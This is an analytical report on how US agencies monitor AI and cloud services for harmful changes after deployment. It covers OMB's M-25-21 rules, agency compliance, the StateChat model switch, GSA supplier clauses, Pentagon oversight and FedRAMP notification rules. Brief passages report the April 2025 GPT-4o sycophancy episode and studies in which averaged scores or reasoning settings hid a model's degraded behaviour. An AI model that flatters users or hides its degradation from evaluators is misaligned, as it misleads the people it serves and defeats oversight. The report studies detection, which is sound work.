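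Some outcomes arrive too slowly for these methods. It may take an appeal to show whether an agency was right to refuse a claim. If appeals take three months, detecting a problem takes three months plus the time the score needs to climb. Reviewers can recheck files sooner, but they will find only errors that the file reveals, and a file containing an averaged Robodebt income looked consistent.

Errors that affect only a small group are the hardest to detect. If errors double for a group that makes up 2% of claimants and stay the same for everyone else, the overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.04%, which no realistic monitor would notice. Scoring the group separately would reveal the change, but only about two of every 100 random daily checks would come from that group, so detection would take nearly seven months.

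Checking 20 cases a day from that group would cut this to about three weeks, provided the agency knows who belongs to it. DWP had good enough data on only one of nine protected characteristics. Running many scores also produces more false alarms. Twenty groups with 20 checks each would take 400 checks a day and, at the looser setting in the table, produce a false alarm about every 25 days. After investigating several false alarms, staff may start to ignore real ones.

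### Changes that the measurements leave out

All of these calculations assume that somebody has defined what counts as an error. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, uses a simple measure of change between versions:

*D* = the share of test requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes

The outcomes are types of action, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. A benefits assistant that started referring far more people to staff would produce a high *D*. If it kept answering but began giving the wrong deadline for appeals, *D* would be zero. *RADE* acknowledges this gap and recommends also scoring whether answers are correct.

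Combining many measures into one figure can also hide a change. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, the average across seven kinds of bad behaviour did not move, although two of the seven shifted clearly. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes something similar in a Claude model that its maker, Anthropic, documents as unchanging. One component of the model's bias halved over time while a related one stayed exactly the same.

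Test results also depend on a model's settings. One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators sometimes turn reasoning off to save money, so an agency that tested the model with reasoning on and ran it with reasoning off could miss the problem. These were small models that Kaplan had altered on purpose, and ordinary updates may do much less damage.

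OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Outside researchers now measure the problem too. *DelusionEval* (2026) found that the rate of delusional content rose from about 32% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% in GPT-5.4. Sycophancy in GPT-5.4 was about 21%, roughly the same as in GPT-4 Turbo. A newer version can therefore be worse than the one it replaces, or improve in one way but not in another.

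But a test added after an unexpected problem covers only that problem. In April 2025, the people who came closest to catching the problem before release were testers who had a vague sense that something was off but no score to support it. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good.

A yearly audit would almost certainly have missed the faulty version, which lasted five days, but it could have found the weakness behind it. An auditor who visited a month earlier and asked what happened when testers' doubts conflicted with good test results would have learned that OpenAI reviewed general behaviour less formally than safety risks. That finding would have applied to the next update, whatever it contained. An auditor could make the same check on a government service only if the agency had kept its testers' comments as well as their scores.

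## US federal agencies and the duty to monitor high-impact AI

OpenAI decided for itself what to test before it released the April 2025 update, but US federal agencies have less freedom with their own systems. Three weeks before that update, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for the executive branch, told agencies to monitor their riskiest AI for changes after deployment. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as memorandum M-25-21, gave them until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that did not.

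A duty to monitor addresses much of the complaint that audits are too slow, provided that agencies apply it to the right systems and actually monitor them.

### Which systems the duty covers

AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for" decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing people who apply to enter the country and detecting benefit fraud. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must then publish a summary.

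OMB's high-impact label can apply with or without human oversight, so having a person make the final decision doesn't rule it out. But OMB also accepts that AI can contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it. Suppose a US agency ran something like DWP's fraud model, which pauses some payments until a caseworker has checked them. The agency could argue that the model isn't a principal basis for the decision on the claim, because the caseworker makes it. That argument doesn't work for the pause, which happens before any caseworker has looked at the file. Whether the model counts as high-impact therefore depends on whether the agency chooses to describe the pause or the decision on the claim.

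OMB's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed formula, so the duty to monitor would almost certainly not have covered it, and probably would not have covered much of Michigan's fraud system either. OMB's definition of an AI system also leaves out common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as word processors. That exception made sense for spelling checkers, but its application to a chatbot that a supplier has added to a word processor is much less clear.

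### What agencies have to do

For each high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and appeal where appropriate. Most agencies must also publish an inventory of all their AI uses at least once a year.

OMB requires monitoring "designed to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to an AI system after deployment", and changes in its data or how people use it. This covers a supplier's update and drift caused by a new mix of claimants. But OMB sets no interval between checks and no error rate that counts as failure, and it requires testing and human review only "where feasible". An agency that sampled a few dozen outputs every six months could plausibly say it was monitoring.

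Larger changes should lead to a fresh assessment. OMB defines a significant modification as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions in which people use it, that meaningfully alters its impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". The update can change the system's functions, structure, performance or purpose. Adding web search to a clinical chat tool could therefore qualify even if the model stayed the same.

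The definition is sensible but circular in practice, because an agency can't know whether its old test results have become misleading until it repeats some of the tests. To determine when a full reassessment is due, the agency needs to run a small, routine test after every update, which OMB does not explicitly require.

Each agency also writes its own rules for reassessment, because OMB asks only that the impact assessment include a schedule for periodic reassessments and requirements for reassessment after significant modifications. OMB sets no deadline for finishing a reassessment and does not tell agencies to publish it. The 30-day deadline in OMB's guidance is for reporting to OMB, not for retesting. The main text applies that deadline to granting or revoking a waiver, while the summary table applies it to significant modifications.

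The independent reviewer works "within the agency" and must not have helped to develop the system. The reviewer checks the impact assessment and raises concerns, which go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give that decision to someone accountable for what the AI use is meant to achieve. That official will know the programme well, but will also have a reason to want the system running. The reviewer cannot stop the system and has no duty to examine the monitoring results later.

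OMB gives inspectors general no role in this process, though they can audit it under their own powers. A later auditor would at least have a dated assessment, the reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepted the risk.

There are two formal exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has approved them, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. OMB doesn't define "limited", and a six-month pilot making 1,000 decisions a day would handle about 180,000 cases.

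Otherwise, an agency whose high-impact system does not comply must "safely discontinue" using it. The memorandum sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using such a system.

### The April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the one-year deadline and compared their answers with the published inventories.

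| Agency | What it did or reported | What was unfinished or unclear in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them | The results of the monitoring |
| Labor | Kept one high-impact use, which removes personal information; paused or stopped uses that fell short | How many uses it stopped |
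| NASA | Removed uses that fell short and kept one high-impact use | Monitoring procedures and independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot | Appeal processes for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Copilot tools as not high-impact | Its reasons |
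| General Services Administration (GSA) | Published an inventory and reported no terminations | Which uses were high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No public update | Almost everything |

The deadline had some effect. VA took four uses out of service, about 4% of those it had deployed, and the Labor Department and NASA say they stopped using systems that did not meet the requirements. Yearly audits would have taken much longer to examine 90 systems at one department.

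A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring procedures as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. Unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied, NASA should have stopped using the system. The inventory was useful here because NASA had to answer a separate question about each requirement, which is harder to do with a general assurance.

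VA gave the most complete account, but its entries describe the safeguards in place without showing how well the systems perform. An entry could accurately describe a monthly check even if that check had found a serious fault every time. An inspector general could learn more by picking five of the 90 systems and asking for the last three sets of results. The four uses that VA withdrew would be even easier to check, because a system returned to pre-deployment should have no new patients in its logs.

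VA's answer also left out the clinical chat tools, which it had never labelled high-impact.

The missing updates matter more than most of the published ones. Homeland Security, whose update was missing, was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept the shutdown as an excuse because officials had known the date for a year. They had known about most of the requirements for two years. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar rules since the Biden administration issued them in March 2024.

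Staff shortages could make compliance harder. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that an Agriculture Department IT official considered it impossible to keep a person involved because the department had lost so many staff. Human oversight and monitoring both require someone to read outputs, and agencies will probably find it easier to cut that work than to switch off a system that saves staff time.

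### Reclassification as a way out

The Energy Department's two Copilot tools, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, were Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, and Copilot Studio, which people use to build their own assistants. The earlier inventory listed both as high-impact. After the department changed the label, the memorandum did not require testing, monitoring or an independent review for either tool.

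The new label may well be correct. An assistant that summarises meetings at a research laboratory is not a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, and officials may have been too cautious when they first filled in the new form. Monitoring every office chatbot as closely as a system that diagnoses patients would also take staff away from systems that need closer monitoring. The EPA could make a similar argument about its records system.

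But the risk from a general-purpose tool depends on how people use it. If a laboratory manager used Copilot Studio to build an assistant that ranked job applicants, that use would fall within the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, whatever label the department had given Copilot Studio as a whole. Someone would need to look at what staff had built, as VA's inspectors did when they read 79 clinical prompts.

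OMB has made it easier for agencies to reclassify an AI use as not high-impact than to ask for a waiver. A waiver needs a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. An agency that calls a use not high-impact seems to need a written explanation only if the use falls in a category presumed to be high-impact. This may partly explain why FedScoop found so few waivers. The Energy Department was one of the only agencies using one. Its waiver excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

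If wrongly reclassifying a system removed its daily monitor and left only a yearly audit, the doubled error rate in the earlier example would cause about 75 times as many extra wrong decisions before anyone detected the increase.

Auditors could deal with much of this problem by comparing each year's inventory with the last and asking for evidence behind every downgrade. They would need the old inventories, which an agency may overwrite when it uploads a new file, and risk levels for both years, which the Labor Department had not previously published. Periodic audits suit this work because a wrong label stays in the inventory until someone changes it.

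### A new model for the State Department's chatbot

The State Department provided a clear test of the modification rule in early 2026, when it replaced the model behind StateChat, its internal chatbot. StateChat had reached 62,000 employees in two years, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps pay for federal IT projects.

On 27 February President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported on 3 March that the State Department would move to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that the Treasury and the federal housing agency were also dropping Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) later cited an internal document confirming the State Department's switch from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

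StateChat's new model had older training data than the one it replaced. The internal document gave its cutoff as May 2024, while a source told Nextgov/FCW that the Claude version's training data ran to June 2025. The new model's training data therefore could not include the result of the November 2024 US presidential election. A diplomat who had learned to trust StateChat on recent events would now get worse answers to the same questions.

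Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had to move them to another approved model by 6 March, a week after the president's order. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so each move could also have changed how the assistant behaved.

The switch from Claude to GPT-4.1 fits OMB's definition very well. The department replaced the underlying structure, and any earlier evaluation of Claude provided little information about GPT-4.1. Documentation that described the chatbot's knowledge as running to mid-2025 had become misleading. Even a move to a much better model would have met this part of the definition.

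Yet the department may have had no duty to reassess it. The reassessment requirement applies only to high-impact uses, and the State Department had just two left in April. FedScoop did not name them, but a general office chatbot was probably not one. The department's statement to Nextgov/FCW discussed compliance with the president's order but did not mention a reassessment. If staff did test the new model, OMB's rules did not require the department to publish the results.

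A team checking 100 answers a day could have graded 700 in a week, enough for a basic test. If Claude was known to get 2% of such answers wrong, the team could have expected about 14 errors from an equally good model and about 28 from one with twice the error rate, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The test could have shown which common tasks had got worse, though it would not have covered every task that 62,000 people use a chatbot for.

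The order to switch also shows a gap in the memorandum. OMB seems to assume that an agency can postpone a change, or stop using the system, until it understands the risk. But the president ruled out the old model before anyone could assess the new one. For a high-impact system, the department would have had to test the new model very quickly, suspend the service or use a waiver.

### What suppliers have to announce

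An agency can monitor for changes more easily if its supplier tells it when they happen. In March 2026 GSA proposed contract terms on this in a draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). (Separate rules govern change notices for government cloud services.)

The draft required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give agencies at least 30 days to use a new major version of a model alongside the old one before replacing it, or at least 15 days for a minor version. Contractors also had to report any change that materially increased bias or weakened safety limits within seven days of identifying it, and give 30 days' notice before adding a new company to the supply chain.

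The seven-day rule would have done little to limit a fault like the one in GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed about two days after recognising it. A notice sent on the last permitted day would have arrived several days after the fix. It could still have helped an agency find and recheck the affected work, but only if the agency had kept logs.

The supplier also decides whether a change is material enough to report. The draft's more useful provision for monitoring let the government run its own automated tests on the live system at any time. GSA wrote its clause to override conflicting commercial terms, which would include a provider's limits on independent testing. An agency could use the testing provision to run the cheap hourly checks that Chauvin and colleagues devised, and nothing in the draft would stop it from sharing the results with its inspector general.

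Suppliers objected to the draft. The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a narrower version published in June. That version covered only language models that process government data, and exempted those included in common commercial products or incidental to the purchase. If that exemption applied to an assistant inside office software, suppliers could change one of the most widely used kinds of government AI without giving notice under the clause.

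GSA issued the final clause in the autumn, and it took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described it as a departure from the normal purchasing regulation that agencies could use before formal rulemaking. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes with approval that the final clause still combines notice of model changes, access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The periods may differ from those in the March draft. Zava argues that notice alone isn't enough, because a buyer also needs time with the new model to find out whether it works.

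Some suppliers must now announce model changes, but mainly under new contracts. The clause would not have made the State Department's transition less disruptive, because the customer, not the supplier, ended the arrangement.

Agencies also have to learn which contract terms work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, GSA and VA. None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, including lessons about testing requirements, because their policies did not require it. If an agency finds a loophole in its notice terms, the next buyer may therefore not learn of it. All four agreed to change their policies.

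### The Pentagon's separate rules

OMB's memorandum does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal category that includes weapons, intelligence systems and the command of military forces. The Department of Defense (DOD) is also exempt from listing its individual AI uses in a public inventory. DOD has its own approach, Responsible AI, based on ethical principles adopted in 2020 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work.

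GAO reviewed this approach in response to a Senate committee report and published its findings on 14 October 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI use. The projects included weapons with target recognition and a way to see through camouflage (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). At least one involved agentic AI.

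EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven respondents said their system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles.

An office that answered "don't know" may still have monitoring planned, since an engineer might have arranged it without telling the official who answered the survey. But someone has to receive the alerts and have the authority to act on them, and if the office responsible for a system can't say whether monitoring will happen, it probably hasn't given anyone that job. The seven positive answers also call for some caution, because they describe intentions and the survey did not test whether the monitoring worked.

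The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole department. GAO did not pick the ten uses at random, and it warned against generalising from them. Even in a random sample, three uncertain answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the real total was higher.

Some respondents gave informative reasons, though the numbers are small. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the department's Responsible AI tools in its classified environment. The Air Force complained that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. More frequent audits would not solve either problem, but an auditor with the right clearance can report both to Congress.

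### Three people for a growing job

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The division belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which sets AI policy for the Pentagon, while the individual services carry it out. In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work were unfinished.

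The CDAO also runs a council where the services discuss Responsible AI problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Air Force officials told GAO that they had struggled to learn about other services' practices while building their own oversight structure. The council resumed meeting in the same month that GAO's survey closed, though the timing may be a coincidence. It still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

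*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the number of DOD personnel using commercial AI tools had meanwhile risen nearly 19-fold, from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The June figure was about 43% of the workforce. Many of these people presumably use AI for routine office tasks, so the number of risky uses may have grown much more slowly. Still, with three staff, the division had one person for every 500,000 users, and filling all ten posts would reduce that to one for every 150,000. Any detailed monitoring has to happen within the services, and three of the ten respondents there could not say whether it would.

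The department's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force and faster development, and said that Responsible AI should use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. In August 2025, the department had moved the CDAO from under the deputy secretary to under the head of research and engineering. Emil Michael, who holds that post and is also the chief technology officer, announced the growth in users as a success. An office can do honest work under a manager who wants rapid adoption, but it will find it harder to tell that manager to slow down.

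Michael has also described using AI to draft the reports that Congress requires from the department, cutting staff time from 200 hours to five. If the drafts are accurate, members of Congress may get the reports sooner. But legislators have few ways to learn about military systems besides asking the agency, and an official who spends five hours on a report has less time to notice what the draft left out.

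GAO began its audit in September 2024 and published its report 25 months later. Its survey ended in August 2025, 14 months before publication and four months before the rapid growth in users began. If a surveyed system was updated every three months on average, it had only about a 1% chance of staying the same until publication, though weapons software may change less often. However, GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, and its findings about the missing charter and unfilled posts do not depend on any particular model.

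Based on those findings, GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. DOD agreed to both recommendations in an email. CDAO officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring.

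## FedRAMP: continuous monitoring of government cloud services

Federal agencies have monitored the security of their cloud services for about 15 years, much longer than they have monitored AI. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs, checks whether commercial cloud services are secure enough for federal use. OMB set it up in 2011 so that agencies would not each have to examine the same service from scratch. Agencies often rent AI models from cloud companies, so FedRAMP's rules about changes to cloud services also cover many model updates. FedRAMP's history also shows what can happen to monitoring reports after a supplier sends them.

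### Monthly reports and permission to change

In the original model, an independent assessor examined a service and an agency official decided whether to authorise it. Other agencies could then reuse the assessment. According to FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Overview*, the provider uploaded an up-to-date inventory of the system every month, along with a list of known weaknesses and plans for fixing them. Some agencies also required the raw results of vulnerability scans. Officials at each agency had to review this material and decide whether the risk was still acceptable. An assessor, usually a company the provider had hired, examined the service again every year.

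Providers also needed permission for most changes classed as significant, meaning those likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* lists nine steps. The provider met the agency official, presented an analysis of the security impact and brought in an assessor, who wrote a test plan. If the official approved the request, the provider made the change and the assessor tested it. The official then decided whether to accept the result, have the provider fix the problems or have it restore the old version. The National Law Review reported that an agency could suspend or revoke the authorisation of a provider that failed to request permission.

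FedRAMP's continuous monitoring requirements were stricter than anything OMB now requires for high-impact AI, but in practice the monitoring was narrower than it looked. FedRAMP acknowledges in *What's Changing in 2026* that most people involved had come to understand "continuous monitoring" as vulnerability scans, and that providers mostly used their remediation plans to keep operating with weaknesses for long periods.

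### What slow approval cost

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in December 2023 that agencies often took 4 to 12 months to deal with a request for a significant change. FedRAMP (2025) quoted that figure in a harsh review of its own past, which blamed a few overburdened agency security teams for delaying new features across the government. New services waited even longer for FedRAMP's final authorisation, which took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

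Many companies responded by building separate government versions of their products, which they could leave unchanged while they improved the commercial ones. FedRAMP described the government versions as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive. Its April 2025 draft of new rules argued that the "devastating bottleneck" also made services less secure, because it obstructed improvements. FedRAMP gave no count of the weaknesses that stayed open for this reason. The trade group wanted faster sales and FedRAMP was promoting its own reform, so both had reasons to make the old process look bad. But the basic complaint is plausible. If a cloud company retires an AI model 18 months after launch, as Microsoft normally does, a 12-month approval would take up two thirds of the model's life.

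Whether approval is worth the wait depends on how soon somebody would otherwise notice a bad change. Suppose a good update prevents 20 wrong decisions a day and a bad one causes 20. Approval takes four months, and reviewers stop half of the bad updates. Delaying a good update then allows about 2,400 wrong decisions that it would have prevented. If the only later check is a yearly audit that finds faults after 10 months on average, approval prevents an average of 3,000 wrong decisions for each bad update that a provider proposes.

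| Time to approve | Time to find a bad update afterwards | Share of updates that must be bad for approval to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 months | 44% |
| 4 months | 1 week | 97% |
| 2 weeks | 10 months | 9% |

The first two rows support FedRAMP's case for dropping the permission requirement, provided somebody is actually watching the system afterwards. The third suggests that a quick approval could still be worthwhile where nobody is watching. The table assumes good and bad updates matter equally, which is often wrong in security, where one bad change can expose a whole department's files. If the harm from a bad update were ten times the benefit of a good one, the 44% would fall to about 7%.

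### From permission to notice

In July 2024 OMB told FedRAMP to develop processes that let providers make changes without advance government approval. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced in February that providers with existing authorisations could choose to notify their customers instead of asking permission. FedRAMP hoped most would do so by the end of the year.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP published in June, make that option a requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that they took effect on 4 July for new certifications under 20x, FedRAMP's newer and more automated approach. (FedRAMP now calls its approval a certification, to distinguish it from an agency's own decision to use a service.) Existing services have until 1 January 2027 to comply, and those under the older approach then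 have a grace period until June 2027 for the rules on changes, so it is too early to know how well notification works.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the questions a provider must answer, in this order:

1. Is the change significant? If not, these rules do not apply.
2. Would it probably change the certification class of the whole service? The classes run from A to D, with D giving the most assurance.
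3. If not, is it routine and recurring, like regular maintenance?
4. If not, is it transformative, meaning that it alters the service's risks or needs major new design and testing?
5. If it is none of these, it is adaptive.

| Type of change | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Certification class | Get a new assessment, since notice alone is not enough |
| Routine recurring | Nothing, as these changes are exempt from formal notice |
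| Adaptive | Notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Notify agencies at least 30 business days before starting, again at least 10 business days before, within 5 business days after finishing, and within 5 business days after completing the checks |

Agencies get about six weeks' warning of a transformative change but have no general power to stop it. An agency that objects can complain, change its own settings or stop using the service, though leaving within six weeks may be unrealistic if thousands of staff depend on it. FedRAMP can require prior approval from a provider that is under a formal plan to correct its failings. In an emergency, a provider can make any of these changes and send the paperwork afterward.

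The April 2025 draft would have required an outside assessor to agree before a provider could go ahead with a transformative change. The final rules only recommend an outside review, and only where a security decision needs human judgement. FedRAMP also dropped a recommendation that providers automatically opt agencies out of transformative changes where possible.

### A patch, a new model and a new power to act

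A security patch is a routine recurring change if the provider installs such patches regularly and this one breaks nothing. The provider sends no formal notice for it. Notifying agencies about every patch would make important notices easy to miss. A patch that interrupts the service or needs complicated steps would probably be an adaptive change.

A new model version will usually count as an adaptive change. FedRAMP's example is adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services. The agency may not learn of the new model until two weeks after it goes into use. If this rule had applied to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could have sent its notice as late as 9 May, about ten days after it withdrew the faulty version.

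If a chatbot that could only read case files gains the ability to edit them or email claimants, the change is probably transformative. FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes include a new AI capability that affects federal data "in a different way than existing services or capabilities". The agency should then get at least six weeks' notice, which is enough time to test the new ability, restrict it or turn on logging.

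The answers become less clear when the details change:

- FedRAMP's example refers to adding a model, while many updates replace one. Replacing a similar component can also be adaptive, but a company that ships a new version every week might call it part of its "regular development cycle". That would make it routine, with no notice at all.
- A service may already let ordinary software edit case files. The provider could then argue that an AI agent making the same edits doesn't affect the data in a different way, even though no person now chooses each edit.
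- A new model may be much better at using tools that the service already had. The provider has added no new feature, so the change looks adaptive, but an assistant that used to give up after three steps may now complete thirty.
- The rules cover only what providers do. If VA itself turned on web search in Copilot Chat, no notice was due, and the same goes for an agency that moves its own chatbot to another model.

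Providers classify their own changes. FedRAMP's draft guidance of May 2025 made the provider "solely responsible" for this and warned against using the examples as a checklist, because a change that transforms one service may be minor for another. FedRAMP also expected the vast majority of notifiable changes to be adaptive. That flexibility is reasonable for engineers, but it lets providers choose between sending one notice after an adaptive change and waiting six weeks and sending four notices for a transformative one. The April 2025 draft required providers to use the most serious type likely to apply. The final rules omit that instruction, although they still require providers to consider whether a change is transformative before considering whether it is adaptive.

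An auditor could check whether providers classified changes to suit themselves, since providers must keep records of how they classified them. The April 2025 draft let agencies request these records, but the final rules require providers to produce them only for FedRAMP, which does not receive them routinely. Providers must keep the change notices for 12 months. GAO's latest audit of cloud security took 14 months, so auditors would need to collect the old notices at the start, before providers could delete them.

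### The reports that two agencies could not show they had read

That audit, GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), came out in June and examined the agencies' side of the arrangement. GAO looked at two cloud systems each at the State Department, the Transportation Department, VA and the Small Business Administration (SBA): a platform for building applications and a finished application. GAO did not name the systems, so it is unclear whether any of them used AI.

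GAO assessed three practices. Agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems. Three systems had complete procedures for responding to security incidents, and five had contracts that properly defined the provider's expected performance, how to measure it and how to enforce it. For monitoring, GAO asked for evidence of four things.

| System | Monitoring plan | Read the provider's reports | Used vulnerability tools | Collected and read logs |
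|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, platform | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| State, application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transportation, both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VA, both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| SBA, platform | Written, but use not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| SBA, application | Yes | Yes | Not shown | Yes |

Every system had a plan, and FedRAMP required every provider to send regular reports. Yet for two of the eight systems, the agency could not show that anyone had reviewed the reports. State officials said they did not hold monthly monitoring meetings with the platform's provider, where staff usually review such reports, and that the responsible teams had moved in a reorganisation. VA's policy requires it to collect logs from all its cloud systems, but VA gave GAO no evidence that it had collected or read them for either system.

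Some of these gaps may be record-keeping failures. In its draft report, GAO criticised the Department of Transportation for not documenting its use of vulnerability tools on one system. The department found the documents during the comment period, and GAO withdrew the finding. The State Department responded with written procedures for reviewing reports, but GAO kept its recommendation because a procedure does not prove that anyone followed it.

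GAO did not test whether the unread reports contained anything urgent, and its sample is too small to give a rate for the whole government. But a 2023 GAO review of cloud security at four other agencies, including Homeland Security and the Treasury, also found gaps in monitoring. Three years later, nine of the 35 recommendations from that review were still not fully in place.

More data therefore did not reliably produce more supervision. A provider can send reports on time every month for years after the person who should read them has moved to another office, without either side noticing. Only a slow outside audit found the problem, because the auditors asked the agencies for proof of what they had done with the reports. All 12 recommendations from the 2026 review were still open in August.

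Each agency must decide for itself whether to accept the risk of using a cloud service, and must keep monitoring that risk. FedRAMP says that far too many people in government and industry took its authorisation to mean that the government as a whole had accepted the risk. This misunderstanding may have made officials less careful, because someone who thinks the risk has already been accepted has little reason to read the monthly report.

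### Fewer reports and a test of who answers

Under the new rules, providers will send a summary every three months in place of the monthly package. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) lists the contents, which include changes, plans for the next three months, security incidents and, for most services, weaknesses that the provider does not intend to fix. Agencies must review every report. Most providers must also hold a quarterly meeting where agencies can ask questions, although the provider chooses the topics. (Providers still have to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems, and FedRAMP wants them to do so more often than before.)

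Less frequent reporting could strengthen oversight by giving agencies fewer reports to read. GAO found that the median agency in its comparison used 56 FedRAMP cloud services. That agency would receive 672 reports a year if every service reported monthly, and 224 if they reported quarterly. At two hours per report, the switch to quarterly reporting would cut reading time from about 1,340 hours a year, most of one person's working year, to about 450, roughly a quarter of it.

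The delay formula from the start gives a sense of what is at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody reads a monthly report closely enough to spot a particular fault. Ignoring the time it takes to write the report, the mean delay is

1 × (1/0.1 − 1/2) = 9.5 months

With quarterly reports and a 50% chance, it is

3 × (1/0.5 − 1/2) = 4.5 months

Quarterly reports work better than the reports they replace if the chance of spotting the fault rises above about 27%. Nobody has measured these chances, and a high-level summary may leave out the detail that would have revealed a fault. If officials ignore the quarterly reports too, the change will make supervision worse. FedRAMP does recognise the problem of volume, and recommends that providers spread their reports over the quarter because hundreds arriving in the same week would overwhelm agencies that use many services.

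To check that providers read its messages, FedRAMP sends each one a test every quarter and counts the replies. It introduced the tests after its messages about an emergency security directive failed to reach providers in 2025 because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. *Testing Readiness* (FedRAMP, 2026) reports that 80% of 635 services responded in March 2026. After a grace period ended on 1 July, providers that failed could lose their certification. In the July test, 99% of services responded, and FedRAMP (2026) published the names of the ten that did not.

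The threat probably explains much of the improvement, though providers also had more time to fix their inboxes. Agencies face no similar test. Once a quarter, FedRAMP could ask each agency for one fact that appears only in a provider's latest report. A correct answer would show that someone had opened the report, though not that an official had thought about it. State and SBA could not show that anyone had opened the reports for their platforms. FedRAMP cannot easily punish an agency that fails to answer, but it could report the failure to the agency's inspector general.

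### Secure systems that make bad decisions

All this monitoring concerns security. FedRAMP (2026) defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. It uses "drift" to mean that a system has departed from its intended and assessed state, for example through a change in its configuration or in who has access. The term does not cover an AI model that gives worse answers because different people are applying for a benefit.

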